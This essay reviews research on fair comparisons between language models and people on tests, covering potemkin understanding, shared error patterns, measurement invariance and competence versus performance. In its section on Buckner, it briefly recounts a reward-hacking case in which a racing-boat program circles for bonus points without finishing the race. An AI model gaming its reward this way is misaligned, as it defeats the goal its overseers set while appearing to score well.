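Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, but they give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the lack of a human comparison. It points out that students often memorise a definition and can't apply it, and that nobody has shown that giving a correct definition is enough to show that a person understands a concept. It also objects to the doubling of the failure rates, which makes the figures look worse. (The post halves the rates for all three tasks, but the researchers say they doubled only those where guessing would be right half the time.) Even so, the post's author doubts that people would fail as often as 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

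The criticism of definitions is good, but Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated it by requiring models to classify some examples correctly as well as give the definition. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better afterwards. But a model had to answer ten more questions correctly to count as understanding a concept. This is a demanding standard, because a model that was right 90 per cent of the time would meet it on only 35 per cent of concepts if its mistakes were independent.

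People sometimes fail to use what they know. The people Studdiford and Lupyan tested presumably all knew what "north" and "behind" mean, but they still got many simple questions about directions wrong. On 15 of the 22 groups of questions, the answers of one model, Gemma-4-12b, correlated with individual people's answers as strongly as people's answers correlated with each other. These results are a reason not to assume that people would almost never fail on rhyme schemes and game theory, though a human baseline would require testing people on those tasks.

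### Do people and models go wrong in the same ways?

The exam argument holds if models have only the misunderstandings that people have, and some studies have compared their mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students? (2025)* looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When the smallest model answered wrongly, it chose the wrong option most popular with students 51.6 per cent of the time. The largest model did so 59.3 per cent of the time, and picking at random among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. The models' mistakes are therefore somewhat like students' mistakes, but the format can't reveal misunderstandings that no student shares, because examiners choose wrong options that will tempt students and the model has to pick one of the options given.

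In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit by using the coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC challenge, where the solver fills in the answer square by square, so there are far more possible wrong answers than anyone could list. They took wrong answers from a study of more than 1,700 people and from two models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. For each wrong answer, they started from a short program that solves the puzzle correctly and had a language model change a few lines. They kept the altered program only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid. Each program they kept is a guess at the rule the solver used.

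In one puzzle, the solver had to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Altered programs could reproduce about half of people's wrong answers and 52 to 63 per cent of the models'. Among the errors reproduced this way, the most common kind for both people and models was choosing the wrong property, as in this puzzle. It accounted for 45 per cent of these errors in people and 43 to 64 per cent in the models. Both also tended to settle on rules simpler than the right one.

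But the match was only partial. Success rates on individual puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between one model and another. A classifier given a human error and a model error on the same puzzle could tell which was which about two-thirds of the time. For the two model setups that were more accurate than people, it wasn't reliably better than guessing.

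These results support the idea that people and models share many misunderstandings, at least on ARC, but they can't show that the two sets are the same. The search starts from the correct rule and makes only a few changes, so it finds misunderstandings that are close to that rule. Any misunderstandings very unlike human ones would probably be among the half that it couldn't explain. Even one of these could let a model pass an exam it should fail.

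More recent models still fall into some traps. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science (2026)* tested nine model setups on calculations where a familiar method no longer applies, for example because the conditions lie outside the range where a formula holds. Among problems whose ordinary version a model could solve, the weakest setup failed 36 per cent of the trap versions and the strongest 3 per cent. Letting the models reason at length reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. On the clearest trap, seven of the nine setups gave exactly the wrong numbers that the researchers had predicted the familiar method would produce.

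This resembles potemkin understanding, because a correct answer to the standard problem didn't guarantee a correct answer to its variant. But a student who has learned a formula without learning when it applies would make the same mistake, and a good examiner would think to test for it. The fall from 36 to 3 per cent also suggests that this weakness shrinks as models improve.

### When the same score means something else

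Comparing people with models needs more justification when a test measures a trait rather than knowledge of a subject. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving such a test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't indicate death as it can for a person.

They use a standard condition called measurement invariance. If ξ is the trait, X the test result and g the group that someone belongs to, it requires that

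F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F gives how likely each result is. In words, anyone with the same amount y of the trait should have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. Suppose two students are equally good at mathematics, but one has trouble with the language of the exam and scores lower. The exam then violates the condition, and the difference in their scores isn't a difference in mathematics.

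A model can look human on a personality test by giving the same answer to every statement. These tests often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring for one of them. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both gets 4 for the first and 2 for the second, an average of 3. People's averages are also often close to 3, so the model appears to have a typical personality.

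Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop tests for it instead. This seems right for claims about personality or general intelligence, but too sweeping for exams whose questions resemble the work the model will do. A company that wants a model to add up invoices can learn something from an arithmetic test without deciding whether the model has the same trait as a good pupil.

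*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology (2025)* argues that when a model's answers fit a human test poorly, the test may not suit the model, rather than the model lacking the trait the test measures. The same caution applies to low scores on ability tests.

### Failing a machine that has the ability

Babies apparently expect unsupported objects to fall. When psychologists show them puppet shows in which an object floats in mid-air, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. Babies also drop their toys without seeming to care where they fall, but this apparently reflects poor control of their hands rather than ignorance that objects fall.

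Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this case to explain the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Sometimes a fairer test confirms that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that might be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This is much better evidence that he lacked the ability than his failure to speak would have been.

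Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. One is to give the machine human limits. An image network receives every pixel exactly, while a person sees the picture through an imperfect eye. Changes too small for people to see can make a network call a cat a dog, and many researchers took this as proof that networks and people see in completely different ways. But when researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, they had to make larger changes to fool the networks, and the altered cats then looked like dogs to people who saw them briefly.

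Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. Networks confidently label some patterns that look like meaningless noise to people, such as a set of striped bars labeled "crossword puzzle". But the network has to choose from a fixed list that doesn't include "striped bars". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. This makes the network's answers less bizarre, but agreement can be above chance and still be weak, and people can pick the best of several bad labels without mistaking the pattern for a crossword.

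In other cases, a fair comparison requires different materials for people and machines, just as psychologists use different rewards for rats and human adults. Firestone applies this to experiments with cropped photographs. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece showing the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops sharply if the piece gets any smaller. Networks' accuracy fell gradually on the same pieces, which seemed to show that they didn't depend on such critical details. But when researchers used pieces chosen with a network, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply. People and networks still rely on different details, but both seem to need some details more than others.

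One difference remained after all three precautions. Nine networks trained to judge whether two simple shapes were the same did little or no better than chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing useful from a million. Firestone reasonably concludes that those networks lacked the ability, although the result doesn't show that later designs lack it.

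### An inflated picture of people

Critics can also be unfair to machines by expecting too much of them. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, accuses such critics of "anthropofabulation", or holding other minds to a human standard while exaggerating how well people meet it. Buckner replies to four common complaints about neural networks: that they need too much data, that strange inputs fool them, that nobody can see why they decide as they do, and that they exploit flaws in how they are rewarded.

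Buckner argues that critics undercount the data a baby learns from, because they treat ten minutes with a new toy as one example. At ten images a second, those ten minutes contain 6,000 images, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. By this count, a baby awake for twelve hours a day sees as many images in about a month as there are in ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million labelled pictures. But thousands of views of one toy are less varied than thousands of photographs of different things, so this count is too generous to the machines. It also doesn't narrow the gap in language data, which Buckner sets aside.

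The replies about explanation and rewards are stronger. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose one of two options, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other. Most then explain why they chose the option they were handed, often without noticing the switch. On rewards, critics often cite a program that learned to steer a racing boat in endless circles, collecting bonus points without finishing the race. But people playing the video game *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues for a small gain in experience points, and this isn't taken as evidence that they can't understand the game.

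These comparisons show that a weakness people share doesn't prove that a machine uses a non-human method. The weakness can still be harmful, and a hospital might reasonably want a better explanation from a diagnostic program than from a doctor.

*Language Models as Models of Language (2024)* finds the same risk in tests of grammar. Critics may demand near-perfect accuracy from a model while dismissing people's errors as slips of attention. People sometimes choose the wrong verb form after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets", so the same error rate in a model would not be evidence that it knows less grammar than they do.

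### Obstacles that people don't face

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) extend the argument to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define competence as the capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions, so they don't have to decide whether a model "knows" anything. They call the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something else may have caused the failure, "auxiliary oversight".

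A model may fail a test because the test demands something beyond the skill it is meant to measure. For example, a researcher can test a model's grammar by asking it which sentence is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by checking which one the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better by the second method, because they don't also have to answer a question about grammar.

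An earlier comparison had found that people handled sentences with several nested clauses better than models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The models may have learned something new from the examples, but the people may also have learned something new from the practice, so the second comparison is fairer.

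It can be hard to decide which of a test's demands are extra. In one puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, which gives MNQ. Models did well at such puzzles but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, so that the solver had to count places in an unfamiliar order. Defenders of the models replied that language models are bad at counting, and that counting isn't part of reasoning by analogy. People have to keep track of places too, but they can easily look back at the shuffled alphabet.

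A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Researchers gave an experimental model a story in which someone put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and had to get larger jars, then asked what was too big. After a few rounds of internal processing, the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A tester who stopped it early would have concluded that it couldn't follow the story.

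Finally, one process in a network can interfere with another. Small networks trained on clock addition may do badly on new sums even after they have learned a method that works for all numbers, because answers memorised earlier in training interfere with it. Their scores rise once further training removes the memorised answers.

Someone could excuse any failure by inventing an obstacle. Researchers can guard against that by removing the proposed obstacle and seeing whether the model then succeeds. If a model solves the shuffled puzzles after someone numbers the letters for it, counting was probably the obstacle. But the help must not do the task itself. Telling the model how far to move the last letter, for example, helps it with the analogy.

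Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method can't be general if it differs from the human one. A model that adds by an unfamiliar method would still be competent at addition if the method worked for any two numbers. A table of memorised sums would not be, and on this view Block's lookup machine, which retrieves stored replies, would not be competent at conversation either. Judging a method by whether it handles new cases seems right, but testers still have to find out how far the method extends.

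### What to conclude from a pass or a fail

The same result supports different conclusions depending on what is known about the method.

| The system's method | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Works like a person's | It can probably do what a person with that result could do | It probably lacks the ability, unless one of the usual human obstacles explains the failure |
| Works differently | It doesn't have the misunderstandings that the exam catches, but may have others | It may have the ability, if the step that failed isn't part of the task |
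| Unknown | It can do questions like these | It can't do these questions under these conditions |

A test can support narrow but useful conclusions even when the model's method is unknown. A model that answers correctly about both 1900 and 2000 isn't simply following misunderstanding A or B. Someone who will use a model under the test's conditions can also act on a failure without knowing its cause. If a model can't read a hospital's forms, the hospital shouldn't rely on it to read them, even if it would do better with a different layout.

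Testers who know that a model's method differs from a person's can aim at that method's weak points. An addition test for children includes some sums with carrying, but a test for a model that tends to go wrong when a column adds up to 9 should include many such columns, which would be odd in a test for a child.

Varied tests help most when we don't know how a machine solves a task. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)* describes two requirements from the social sciences. Results from tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from results of tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a model's scores at recognising, writing and correcting haiku rise and fall together, but separately from its game theory scores, the haiku tests are probably measuring something specific to haiku and not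 just a general skill at following instructions.

The tests also have to differ in ways that could expose a misunderstanding. Ten differently worded questions about 1900 and 2000 would all fail to expose C, but asking how many days there are from 28 February to 1 March 2100 could, since the correct answer is one and C gives two. Having many questions doesn't guarantee variety either. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions for models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average could hide a serious weakness in chemistry.

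Evidence from inside a model can help with both kinds of error. According to Millière and Rathkopf, looking inside a model that failed a test is the most direct way to find out whether something interfered with an ability it has. If the model succeeded, looking inside may reveal a shortcut that the questions didn't expose. They also warn that a pattern researchers find inside a network may have little effect on what the network does. Firestone adds that comparing what happens inside a person and a machine can also be unfair if the two didn't receive the same input.

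Tests and evidence from inside a model work best when each can correct the other. If researchers found that a model stores 1900 as an exception to the rule that every fourth year is a leap year, they could predict that it will wrongly call 2100 a leap year, and then test it. They could also switch off the exception and check whether the model starts to get 1900 wrong.
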